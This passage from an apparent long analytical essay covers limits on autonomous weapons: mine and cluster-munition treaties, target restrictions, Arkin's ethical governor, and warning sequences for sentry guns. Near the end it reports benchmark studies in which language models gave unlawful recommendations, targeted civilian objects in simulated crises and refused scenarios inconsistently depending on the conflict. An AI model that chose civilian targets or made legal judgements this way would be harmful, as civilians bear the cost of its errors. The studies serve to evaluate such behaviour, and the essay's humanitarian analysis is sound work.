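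Wood's approach also depends on two estimates that a commander may not have: roughly how many civilian vehicles are in the area, and how often the weapon mistakes them for tanks. An army that has watched a valley for a month may know the number of vehicles, and good tests may give some idea of the error rate. Without these estimates, the commander can only guess at the risk, and tight limits are safer because they reduce the harm even when both guesses are wrong.

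In practice, the two sides agree more than they appear to. Wood concedes that an autonomous weapon with no limits on time and area "could present grave risks to large areas", but relies on commanders to understand each weapon's failings and keep it where those failings matter least, whereas the ICRC wants a treaty to impose the limits. They mainly disagree about how to handle the risk that remains once limits are in place, and whether armies can be trusted to set them case by case.

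### Limits that treaties already impose

Numerical limits on weapons that trigger themselves are more than a century old. The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) covers sea mines that explode on contact with a ship. It sets a time limit for unanchored mines, which must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, so the mooring limits where they can be dangerous without any need for navigation. The convention also requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed.

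The convention has large gaps. States that did not yet own suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules also apply only if every state fighting in the war has joined the convention. A study of the treaty, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise without being touched. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

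*Amended Protocol II* requires that no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or similar means fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine 120 days after laying. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable 99% of them to meet the second limit.

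These engineering standards are demanding, but they give civilians little protection during the first 30 days because the timer does not distinguish between victims. A mine that explodes under a child on day two still meets the standards. The protocol has separate rules on warnings and indiscriminate use.

The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines lie inside a marked area, monitored by troops, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. The army must clear such an area before leaving it, or hand it over to another state that accepts responsibility for it. Some directional fragmentation mines need no marked perimeter for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them is right beside them and soldiers keep civilians away. For anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance, the protocol requires a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism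 and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and gives no failure rate. For older mines, states could delay meeting the anti-personnel standards by up to nine years.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) comes closest to describing an acceptable autonomous weapon. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but exempts a munition that meets all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
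- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

One exempt munition can therefore strike at most nine objects. The conditions do not limit how many munitions an army fires, so twenty munitions could release 180 submunitions over the same town. The conditions require the disarming mechanisms but, unlike the landmine protocol, set no maximum failure rate for them.

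### Why states banned anti-personnel mines

In 1997, a year after agreeing the 30-day and 120-day limits, most states abandoned that approach for anti-personnel mines and banned them. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority considered the restrictions insufficient to deal with the mines' indiscriminate effects. The treaty text, reproduced by the National Academies Press, covers mines designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A child can trigger such a mine as easily as a soldier can. Limits on time and place reduce the number of civilians who encounter a mine, but do not protect those who do.

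The human precautions were also fragile. Under *Amended Protocol II*, an army no longer has to fence, monitor and clear its minefield if enemy action forces it out of the area and makes this impossible. The exception is realistic, but the minefield is then unguarded just when civilians may start to return.

The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since the ban, although some military powers still refuse to give up mines before their rivals do. It cites this history as a reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The precedent is strong for weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. In the table's terms, almost any civilian who steps on a mine is a false match, so only the area, the time and the number of people nearby can be reduced. A drone that mistook only 1% of civilians for soldiers would be a different case, but it would still have to recognise soldiers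 who were surrendering or badly wounded.

### Machines that attack only machines

A more ambitious limit on targets is not to aim at people at all. John Canning, an influential figure in the early American policy debate, proposed this in slides for a 2006 conference of the NDIA, the American defence industry's association. Armed unmanned systems would automatically find and destroy the enemy's weapons, "not the people using the weapons". They would first use non-lethal means to persuade enemy fighters to abandon their weapons, and then destroy them. Canning also wrote "Let men target men". A machine would need a human operator's permission before targeting people, The Register (2007) explained.

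Sparrow objects to the rule that "machines target machines" because any force strong enough to disable a weapon will usually endanger whoever is near it. A shot at an artillery piece, a tank's cannon or an aircraft's missile rails may kill the crew, and a shot at a naval gun may put a hole in the ship. Canning imagined gentler methods, such as cutting up rifles with diamond-tipped saws, but Sparrow finds these impractical, and a robot would probably struggle to saw through a rifle that a soldier is still using. The rule still has some use, since aiming at an unattended gun is better than aiming at its crew, but it only restricts what the machine aims at, so people nearby may still be hurt.

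Sparrow also raises two objections to asking for permission. If the machine asks only when it classifies a target as doubtful or human, nobody will review the cases it misclassifies. If it has to ask every time, it cannot fight where communications are down or events move too fast, and it is no longer an autonomous weapon. The second objection is true by definition, but it counts against the rule only for someone who wants an autonomous weapon.

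Restricting machines to unmanned targets would protect people much better. Sparrow accepts this but argues that the restriction would "massively restrict" the weapons' military usefulness, and that armies would have little reason to build autonomous weapons that could attack only each other. That argument looks weaker now than it did in 2015, because remotely piloted drones are also unmanned and have become such a threat that a weapon that can only shoot them down is well worth having. On the ground, Sparrow's other worry still applies, because a robotic tank may look just like a crewed one and some vehicles may be able to operate with or without a crew.

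### Firing only at those who are firing

Another rule would let the weapon attack only people or units that are firing at that moment. The weapon could look for muzzle flashes or locate gunshots by sound, which is much easier than judging somebody's intentions. Sparrow grants that a unit still shooting has clearly not surrendered. The rule also suits wars in which fighters wear no uniform. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that in such wars the law often requires soldiers to hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting, and that a machine can often recognise a person using a weapon.

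Gunfire alone does not identify an enemy. A shopkeeper may be shooting at looters, and a friendly patrol may be shooting back at an ambush, so the weapon needs a way to establish who is firing at whom. It also needs a short time limit on returning fire, because ten seconds after a shot, the person who fired may already have thrown the rifle away.

Sparrow's main objection is that enemy troops would stop shooting whenever the weapon was near. This would be lawful, because perfidy means abusing a legal protection, and soldiers who hold their fire in the hope of being overlooked are not pretending to surrender. The weapon could then not attack troops who were moving up or digging in, or lookouts and people laying bombs, who may be taking part in the fighting without firing. Sparrow admits that a weapon that stops the enemy shooting just by circling overhead would be valuable. That might be all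 an army needs to escort a convoy, but it would be far from enough to retake a town.

### Less-lethal arms

The remaining option is to change what the weapon fires. If a machine carries only rubber bullets or similar arms, which Sparrow prefers to call "sub-lethal", its mistakes should kill fewer people. But rubber bullets can hit someone in the temple or the eye, gas can suffocate a person with asthma, and a microwave beam that drives people away by heating their skin can burn those who cannot leave.

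Sparrow adds that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked, even with rubber bullets. A machine that fires them therefore still has to recognise surrender, although missing one is less likely to be fatal. That lower risk may make rubber bullets a good choice for guarding a fence, but a machine armed with them would probably lose to troops with rifles.

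## Rules of engagement written as software

A weapon can check a geographic boundary with only a map and its own position, but most rules of engagement depend on what people are doing. To write such a rule as software, a programmer has to break it into conditions that are either true or false. The programmer also has to specify which combinations permit or forbid a strike, and what the weapon does when it lacks the information to tell whether a condition is met.

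### Translating one rule

Suppose a patrol has this order: soldiers may fire on anyone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, unless the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and they must take feasible precautions first. The order is imaginary, but its terms are standard. In logical form it might look like this, with asterisks on the terms that resist translation:

```
FORBIDDEN to fire on X if:
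    X is protected (medic, prisoner, surrendered, wounded)
    OR expected civilian harm is excessive*
    OR feasible* precautions remain untaken

PERMITTED to fire on X if:
    (X commits a hostile act OR X shows hostile intent*)
    AND no line under FORBIDDEN is true

DEFAULT: hold fire
```

Orders given before a patrol don't repeat the rule against shooting protected people such as medics, because soldiers know it from training. A program contains only what somebody wrote, so its developers have to include that rule explicitly.

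A sensor can register some hostile acts, such as a gunshot, but "hostile intent" is a prediction about what someone will do next. Programmers can replace it with visible signs, such as aiming a rifle or driving at a checkpoint without slowing down, but the code then enforces a different rule from the one the commander issued. It could, for example, classify a driver whose brakes have failed as hostile. "Excessive" requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. "Feasible" depends on what else the force could have done, and the weapon may have no data about that, although a commander can settle part of the question before launch.

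Many logic programs treat anything they cannot prove as false. If the sensors cannot establish whether X is protected, such a program would treat "X is protected" as false and could allow the shot. A safe translation of the rules has to treat an unknown condition as true in a FORBIDDEN rule and as false in a PERMITTED rule.

It is easy to write software that treats an unclear answer as a yes. In *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012) of the US Naval Postgraduate School published software that runs missions for underwater vehicles. In the test version, a person answers the program's questions, and any answer except "n" or an empty value counts as yes. If a tester typed "unsure" when asked whether a search had succeeded, the program would continue the mission as if it had. This is harmless in a rehearsal with yes-or-no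 answers, but the same convention in a weapon could kill someone.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The idea of checking a weapon's strikes against coded rules goes back to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. He proposed a project on it to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) notes that researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first working program that reasons explicitly about ethics. The program is called a "governor" after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits.

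The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. A proposed strike goes through these steps:

1. The control software proposes a strike. In the prototype it proposed one against every enemy target it identified, so that all the restraint came from the governor.
2. Another program turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "target is within the kill zone". Each identification carries a certainty score, which must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
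3. The governor checks every active prohibition, and a single match blocks the strike. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them takes special two-key permission. Those from the mission's rules of engagement go into a temporary store.
4. The governor looks for a positive obligation to fire, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, it blocks the strike.
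5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that will destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians.
6. If the search succeeds, the governor gives permission to fire. If any step fails, it blocks the strike and reports the reason, and the drone carries on with its mission.

Step 4 goes further than the imaginary patrol order, which only permits soldiers to fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that people should have to specify which targets the mission requires the weapon to attack, which also makes it easier to establish who is responsible. The weapon therefore won't attack a lawful target that nobody listed. But the requirement also removes a kind of mercy, because a soldier who may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy can decide not to, whereas the governor allows any strike that passes the tests.

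For step 5, the team gave each weapon made-up statistics. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The search starts with the most effective weapon. It tries each release point from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated casualties and damage. If the harm is still too high for the target's military importance, the search moves on to a less effective weapon. It stops at the first weapon that passes, so it may miss one that would harm fewer civilians.

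### Two simulated flights

Arkin's team tested the governor in a computer simulation of a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. On one flight, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside its kill zone. The control software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because a rule prohibited attacking targets near cultural landmarks. The scene re-enacted a 2006 event in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

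On the other flight the drone found a convoy with a hospital to its west, an apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The rules required the drone to attack convoys, and no prohibition applied to this one. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It chose one that spared both but might kill whoever was in the taxi.

The program chose a GBU-12 bomb. By the team's figures, a Hellfire missile would have endangered civilians only within 20 feet, and four Hellfires would have had about a 59% chance of destroying the convoy if each had an independent 20% chance. The duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm calls for comparing these options, but the program approved the bomb without doing so. A commander who compared them might still prefer the bomb for its 90% chance of destroying the convoy.

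Getting accurate information about targets is the hardest part of the problem, and the simulation supplied it. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies assumed accurate identification of targets and provided the necessary information up front. The cemetery was on the map, and the people identified as fighters were fighters. The flights therefore show that the logic gave the results its designers wanted when its inputs were correct. Arkin and colleagues call the work "proof of concept only" and say that its constraints will not necessarily capture what a battlefield requires. The program could also notify friendly forces to take surrendered or wounded targets prisoner, but neither flight used that branch.

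Arkin did not know whether the Department of Defense would ever use the system, and told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in such projects get little or no feedback.

### Overriding the governor

An operator can, alone and without giving a reason, stop a strike the governor has allowed. Ordering a strike it has blocked requires two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. They must first read and tick off each prohibition they are about to break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

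The argument for allowing forbidden strikes comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that leaders facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues allow for this but suggest that it may be wiser to leave the option out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That seems the better choice, because if two officers can switch off the prohibitions, the governor does not protect against an unlawful order they both support.

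The team's override logic could also permit a strike the operator meant to stop, because the override is a toggle that reverses whatever the governor has set. Suppose an operator cancels a permitted strike and leaves the override on. The convoy then passes a hospital, and the governor withdraws permission. Under the logic as written, the toggle reverses that decision too and permits the strike. The two-person rule would have to prevent this, or engineers could avoid it by building separate controls for stopping a strike and for forcing one.

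### Checking the orders before launch

Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School concentrated on the mission orders. In their design, a mission is a series of goals, each with a next step for success and another for failure. Their example sends an underwater vehicle to search Area A, take a sample there, search Area B, meet another vehicle and return to base. Before launch, a person rehearses the mission by answering the program's yes-or-no questions in every possible way.

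The basic mission has three yes-or-no questions, which would allow eight sequences of answers, but only six can occur because the program skips the question about the sample if the search fails. The team then added two ethical constraints, one of which reads: "If ethical search of Area A is not possible, go to Goal 4." This raised the number of questions to eight, which would allow 256 sequences, but only 19 could occur, and the team examined them all.

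The rehearsal also revealed an order that may have been a mistake. The vehicle returned home if it failed to get a sample in Area A and continued if it succeeded, which seems backwards if the purpose was to get a sample. The program executed the orders exactly as written, so only a person who knew the mission's purpose could notice the problem.

Exhaustive rehearsal works only if the orders contain no loops. If a vehicle may repeat a search until it finds something, the number of cases is unlimited unless the software caps the repeats or the time. The later version on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* page automatically checks for loops and gives each goal a third outcome, "exception", besides success and failure. Its example missions include tracking a lifeboat and defending a merchant ship from pirates.

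The 19 sequences cover every possible answer to whether a search is "ethical", but other software or a person has to provide the right one. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, narrow the problem by having the vehicle either abort or refer the matter to a commander when it detects a possible legal restriction, for example if an enemy submarine flees into a protected marine reserve. They call this approach "semi-autonomous" because the vehicle can hand decisions back.

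The team also chose an easy environment, since nautical charts show most seabed infrastructure and civilians are rare underwater. A machine that stopped or asked for help at every legal doubt would get little done on a city street, which may be a good reason not to send it there.

### The codified key

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected that Arkin's governor only filters attacks that other software has proposed. Musandu's alternative keeps the weapon locked until data about the target unlock it. The weapon compiles a time-stamped record called the "codified key", whose fields include the target's location and behaviour, whether it is hostile, and whether it is a combatant. The key then triggers one of 14 rules.

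Under Rule 8, the weapon continuously tracks but does not attack a target that has complied with a surrender demand. Rule 11 applies a ceasefire timetable, and Rule 12 prevents an attack if the key contains errors. If a key triggers more than one rule, the weapon waits for a new key. This is a sensible default for cases such as one sensor indicating that a man has surrendered while another indicates that he is firing.

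In practice, Musandu's scheme differs less from the governor than Musandu suggests, because the governor also blocks any strike that lacks a positive reason. Musandu does leave one more judgement to people by assuming that whoever deploys the weapon has already established military necessity, while Arkin's prototype includes a rating for it.

Some of the rules are alarming. Rule 4 permits attacks on an aggressor's "supporting structures", which could include a house. Rule 9, called "Gotcha", lets the weapon attack a target if it has learned from observation that the target is hostile. Musandu provides no code or tests, so the scheme is most useful as a list of situations that designers should plan for.

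### Good rules, bad inputs

All these designs face an objection that also applied to the drone's settings files: a rule cannot correct a wrong label from the recogniser.

If the software's errors are independent, a long list of conditions for a strike protects civilians fairly well but makes the weapon reject more lawful targets. Suppose a strike requires five conditions and the software judges each correctly 95% of the time (an illustrative figure). A lawful target that meets all five will pass about 77% of the time. A civilian who fails two will pass only about 0.2% of the time, because the software has to get both wrong.

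But the errors are often not independent. A man carrying a camera tripod on his shoulder may look like a combatant and also like someone aiming a weapon, because both judgements come from the same image. In that case the chance of a wrongful strike is closer to 5%.

Arkin's reply depends partly on sensors and software eventually becoming good enough. The design also lets the drone manoeuvre for a better view when its certainty is below the threshold. Prohibitions tied to the map, such as the one on damaging hospitals, hardly depend on recognising the target.

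### Can a computer judge proportionality?

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of the field, concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. Arkin's prototype, however, had a step for this.

The program estimated casualties and structural damage from blast sizes and the positions of people and buildings. A computer can do this kind of calculation well if it has everyone's location. The program then compared the estimate with a table of the collateral damage allowed at each of five levels of military necessity, on a four-level scale from none to high. It allowed no collateral damage at necessity level 1 and a low amount at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 had identical limits, and level 5 allowed high damage with no upper limit.

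The team made up these values for the demonstration. People had also assigned the convoy a necessity of 2, which the team called relatively low in one place and moderate in another. People therefore weighed lives against military advantage before the flight, when they filled in the table and chose the rating.

Better-qualified people could fill in a better table, but they would still have to do it in advance. A target's value can fall sharply within an hour if the enemy retreats, and a rating set that morning would still permit the same number of deaths.

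A commander can avoid much of the difficulty of computing proportionality by setting a stricter limit than the law does, such as forbidding any strike expected to cause a civilian casualty. A computer can apply that limit if it can detect the civilians, but the weapon will pass up some lawful and perhaps important targets. Applying such a limit is not the same as computing proportionality, though it may be more useful than trying to compute it.

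### Situations nobody foresaw

Nallur also objects that designers must choose the rules beforehand, so the machine copes badly with situations they did not anticipate. Early work on logic-based governors found that even simple contradictions between rules made it hard to guarantee how the system would behave.

Holding fire by default is a safeguard only in new situations that match no obligation to attack. For example, an enemy convoy might be carrying captured soldiers to a prison camp. The obligation to attack convoys applies, and if nobody wrote a prohibition about prisoners in transit, the governor will allow the attack. Holding fire can also be dangerous, since the weapon may be defending people.

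Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property, does not solve this problem either. Dennis and Fisher describe a system called ETHAN, which chooses between flight plans for an unmanned aircraft when each may break some rule. Its developers used model checking, an automated technique, to verify that it would choose a plan that broke a rule only if every other plan was worse. The proof relies on labels for the rules each plan would break, and on people to rank those rules. A similar proof could show that a weapon never fires when "near hospital" is true in its software, but not that the software sets "near hospital" to true whenever a hospital is nearby.

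### Asking a language model

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can read a rule in ordinary English and apply it to a case that nobody foresaw, so they might be less brittle than conventional code. However, recent tests suggest that they are better at recalling the rules than at applying them.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions, and people checked them. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, while guessing among the three options would score about 33%.

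These scores are impressive, but the test is fairly easy. In one question, an attack is likely to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage, and the model must identify the main constraint on it. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. The model never has to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Other questions concern paperwork, such as officers' financial disclosures.

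Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *WARBENCH*. They gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. The table shows how often the models' recommendations complied with the law where a legal constraint applied.

| Model | Legal compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
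| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models | 31.0% to 38.5% |
| The same small models, compressed to 4 bits | 7.5% to 14.5% |

Newer models would probably do better than the top three. The small models matter more for a weapon that must work without a radio link, because they can run on board. On a gaming laptop they took an average of 17 to 31 seconds per decision. Compression made them faster but made their decisions much less lawful, and even the compressed versions met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios.

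Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, the largest share. Three military law experts turned proportionality into a checklist for scoring, so the result also depends on judgments they made in advance. The three judges that applied the checklists were language models, all among the nine under test. This could have biased the scores, although the checklists left the judges less room for opinion.

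Models usually broke the law because they failed to identify that a constraint applied. Their refusal rates were a poor guide to how often they complied with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios but complied with the law less often in the rest than Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 8.1%. The three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused the equally violent scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia. In a weapon that holds fire by default, a refusal would only block a strike, but whether the model refused could depend on the conflict.

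*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports on 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose targets over several turns. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. GPT-4o did so even though it had tied for the highest score on the multiple-choice test. The two tests differ in many ways, but GPT-4o's results are a good reason not to treat a high multiple-choice score as evidence of lawful conduct.

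Johns and colleagues described the situation to the models in words, as did Li and colleagues, so somebody had already identified what was there, as in Arkin's simulation. A language model might still be useful as an additional check that can block a strike but never authorise one, since its mistakes would then lead to missed targets rather than civilian deaths.

### What the word "ethical" adds

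Another objection is that a governor makes a weapon look more trustworthy than it is. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes the project as building an artificial "conscience". Officials may find it easier to approve a weapon said to have a conscience than one said to have a list of forbidden coordinates, even if the two behave identically. Commanders may also use such a weapon in riskier places, or blame it when something goes wrong.

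The project's own survey gives some support to the worry about blame. Arkin reports that 40% of respondents held an autonomous robot significantly or very significantly responsible for its own lethal errors. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to technology, so the sample may not represent soldiers or the public.

Arkin proposes a "responsibility advisor", a program that makes operators accept responsibility before the mission. They must read each obligation to fire, tick a box to accept it, look at related cases and then type their name. Like Devitt's advance control directive, the advisor leaves a record of who accepted what. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code.

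It is less clear that the screens would make anyone more careful, since people routinely tick boxes without reading the text beside them. In the team's feasibility experiment, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The team left it to later experiments to test whether real operators would follow the law more closely if they saw those screens.

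## Warnings before force

A warning is a signal, sent before any use of force, that gives people a chance to leave, stop or take cover. It also makes hostile intent easier for software to judge, because people react to it. If a man walking towards a guarded fence stops when a loudspeaker orders him to, he is probably not an attacker. If he keeps walking, he may be one, but he may also be deaf or wearing headphones.

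### Who has a right to a warning

Enemy fighters generally have no right to a warning, and ambushes are lawful. Prisoners of war are an exception. Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention calls the use of weapons against escaping prisoners "an extreme measure" and requires guards to warn them first. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a study of the law on sentry weapons, cites a commentary on the convention which holds that guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses an established "death line". A gun that shot at everything crossing the line would break that rule.

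Article 57(2)(c) of Additional Protocol I requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". People who live beside an ammunition factory should therefore get a warning, even though the factory is a lawful target. The usual reasons for not giving one are that the attack depends on surprise or that there is no time. The duty is older than the protocol, but according to *Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law*, most of the experts whom the ICRC consulted around 1971 felt that the rule "had fallen into disuse". A few years later, states adopted Article 57 by ninety votes to none, with four abstentions.

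A challenge is an order to someone a guard cannot identify, such as "Halt!" or a request for a password. No treaty specifically requires a challenge in war, but attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A challenge is often the easiest way to resolve that doubt. For police, Principle 10 of the UN's 1990 principles on police firearms explicitly requires officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning that they intend to shoot, with enough time for people to respond. Officers may skip this if it would put them unduly at risk, if it would risk death or serious harm to others, or if it would be clearly inappropriate or pointless.

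Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital that fighters use to attack the enemy can lose its protection, but only after the enemy has given a warning and the fighters have ignored it. The warning must set a reasonable time limit "in all appropriate cases", which leaves an exception for troops who come under heavy fire from the hospital and cannot be expected to wait. An autonomous weapon would be badly suited to applying this rule because it would have to establish that the misuse was still going on when the time ran out. It is safer to put hospitals on the weapon's no-strike list and have people give the warning and decide what to do if it is ignored.

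A warning shot uses the weapon itself as the signal. Warships traditionally fire one across a merchant ship's bows to make it stop. Under the London Protocol of 1936, a warship may not sink a merchant ship before getting the passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop when properly summoned or actively resists a search. A merchant ship that takes part in the fighting can lose this protection. A loitering munition cannot take anyone on board, so it could lawfully sink a protected merchant ship only under the exceptions for refusal or resistance, and the refusal exception requires someone to summon the ship first. Warning shots are less advisable on land, where the bullet may hit someone as it comes down, and people who hear the shot may run in the wrong direction or shoot back.

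### What an army can announce in advance

An artillery officer can tell the residents of a particular building to leave by noon. The users of an autonomous weapon often can't be so specific because, as Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) explain in their study *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they may not know the exact target, place or time. They could still announce that drones will attack military vehicles in a certain valley tonight.

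Whether such a general notice helps depends on what it tells people to do. In the earlier example of a short mission over farmland, the drone met 10 civilian vehicles and the expected number of wrong strikes was 0.1. Suppose leaflets tell the residents to get out, and 30 families drive away while the drone is overhead. The drone now meets 40 civilian vehicles, so the warning quadruples the expected number of wrong strikes to 0.4. The leaflets would have helped if they had gone out a day earlier, with the drone grounded until the roads were empty, or if they had told people to leave their vehicles parked.

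### What makes a warning effective

The protocol does not define "effective". In practice, people have to perceive the warning, understand it, believe it and have enough time to obey, and then whoever gave it has to recognise that they have obeyed.

Warnings are harder to perceive than designers may expect. Sound from a loudspeaker loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A speaker producing a painfully loud 120 decibels at one metre produces about 62 at 800 metres in still air, roughly the level of ordinary conversation. Someone walking in a quiet field might understand a spoken warning at that level, but a driver with the windows up and the engine running almost certainly would not, and needs a bright light, a sign or a barrier.

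A loud siren alerts people but does not tell them which way to go. People used to air raids take a siren as a signal to shelter, possibly in the building about to be hit. A spoken warning is clearer, but only to listeners who know the language.

Warnings lose credibility when they are overused. If a loudspeaker by a pasture orders every passing shepherd to halt and nothing ever happens, the shepherds will stop paying attention within weeks. People also have to believe that obeying is safe, because someone who expects to be shot for standing still will run.

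A healthy adult can leave a house in a minute or two, but a family with a bedridden grandmother on the fourth floor needs more time. Even when everything else has gone well, the system can fail to recognise a person's response. If the message is "Leave the area" and a frightened listener lies flat on the ground instead, software that checks only whether he has left will count him as having refused.

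If each of the five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others (an illustrative figure), all five would hold only 59% of the time, even for a harmless person who is willing to obey. If 50 such people approached a fence over a year, the system would wrongly record about 20 of them as ignoring the warning. Repeating the message helps someone who was distracted, but not someone who is deaf or speaks another language.

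### The sequence as a program

A warning takes five steps to program:

1. **Detect.** The sensors pick up a person or vehicle approaching, and the software checks that it is not an animal or a moving branch.
2. **Warn.** The weapon sends the signal, preferably in several forms, such as speech in two languages and a flashing light. If a self-test shows that the speaker has failed, the weapon treats the warning as not given.
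3. **Wait.** A timer starts when the message ends. If it started when the message began, a long message would use up the time people have to obey.
4. **Reassess.** The software takes fresh readings and checks whether the person has stopped, turned back, lain down or raised their hands, and whether the original reason for using force still exists.
5. **Act or stand down.** If the person has done any of these things, the weapon holds fire. If not, it does whatever the rules of engagement allow, which may be no more than calling a guard.

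The most common mistake would probably be to skip most of step 4 and fire when the timer runs out. The program would then treat silence as proof of hostility, when the person may simply not have heard the warning because the loudspeaker was pointing the wrong way. The safe design makes the expired timer one of several conditions for firing, so that a person who ignores a warning but does nothing else threatening is not a target.

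A system can't warn someone it has not detected, and step 1 has caused trouble in practice. Dunnigan (2008) reports in *Humans 1, Technology 0* that South Korea halted a plan to replace human guards along parts of its border with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test in which the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. Sensors have improved a great deal in the nearly two decades since.

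### Counting the seconds

Whether there is time for the full warning sequence depends on how fast the person or object is approaching. As an illustration, suppose the sensors detect everything at 800 metres, the weapon must not let anyone cross a stop line at 200 metres, and the sequence takes 60 seconds: 10 to confirm the detection, 15 for the message, 10 to wait, 15 to repeat the message and 10 to reassess.

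| What is approaching | Speed | Time from 800 m to 200 m | Left over after a 60-second sequence | Time if detection comes only at 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1.4 m/s | about 430 s | about 370 s | 71 s |
| Runner | 6 m/s | 100 s | 40 s | 17 s |
| Vehicle | 15 m/s | 40 s | none (20 s short) | 7 s |
| Missile | 300 m/s | 2 s | none | 0.3 s |

When a person is on foot, there is time to repeat the warning several times, wake an officer and send someone out to talk to them. If a machine shoots that person without warning, somebody either designed it badly or wanted it to act that way. With a missile there is no time for a warning, but none is needed because nobody is aboard to obey it.

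The vehicle is the difficult case, and human guards have killed many families in vehicles at checkpoints. Cutting the message to 5 seconds and dropping the repeat shortens the sequence to 35 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds, and the driver needs most of those to react and brake. Concrete blocks that force drivers to weave through at 5 metres per second gain more time than any software change could, because the same 600 metres then take two minutes.

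The last column shows the possible effect of fog or darkness. According to Janes, the defence publisher, a South Korean border robot that runs along a rail can detect small moving objects more than a kilometre away by day but only a little over 200 metres away at night. It can issue an audible warning automatically, but if the stop line were at 200 metres, the warning at night would come just as the intruder reached it. The designers of an armed version would have to move the line closer, which would increase the risk to whatever the robot protects, or bar the weapon from firing by itself after dark.

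Detecting people further away helps less than it might appear from the table, because the distance at which they can hear the warning soon becomes the limit. A camera with a range of three kilometres can detect a walker more than half an hour before he reaches the stop line, but he will be out of earshot for most of that time.

### Sentry guns that speak

A few manufacturers have built something close to this sequence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) identified only three models of robotic sentry gun: Israel's Sentry Tech and two from South Korea, Samsung's SGR-A1 and DODAAM's Super aEgis II. Their sensors recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so the guns cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

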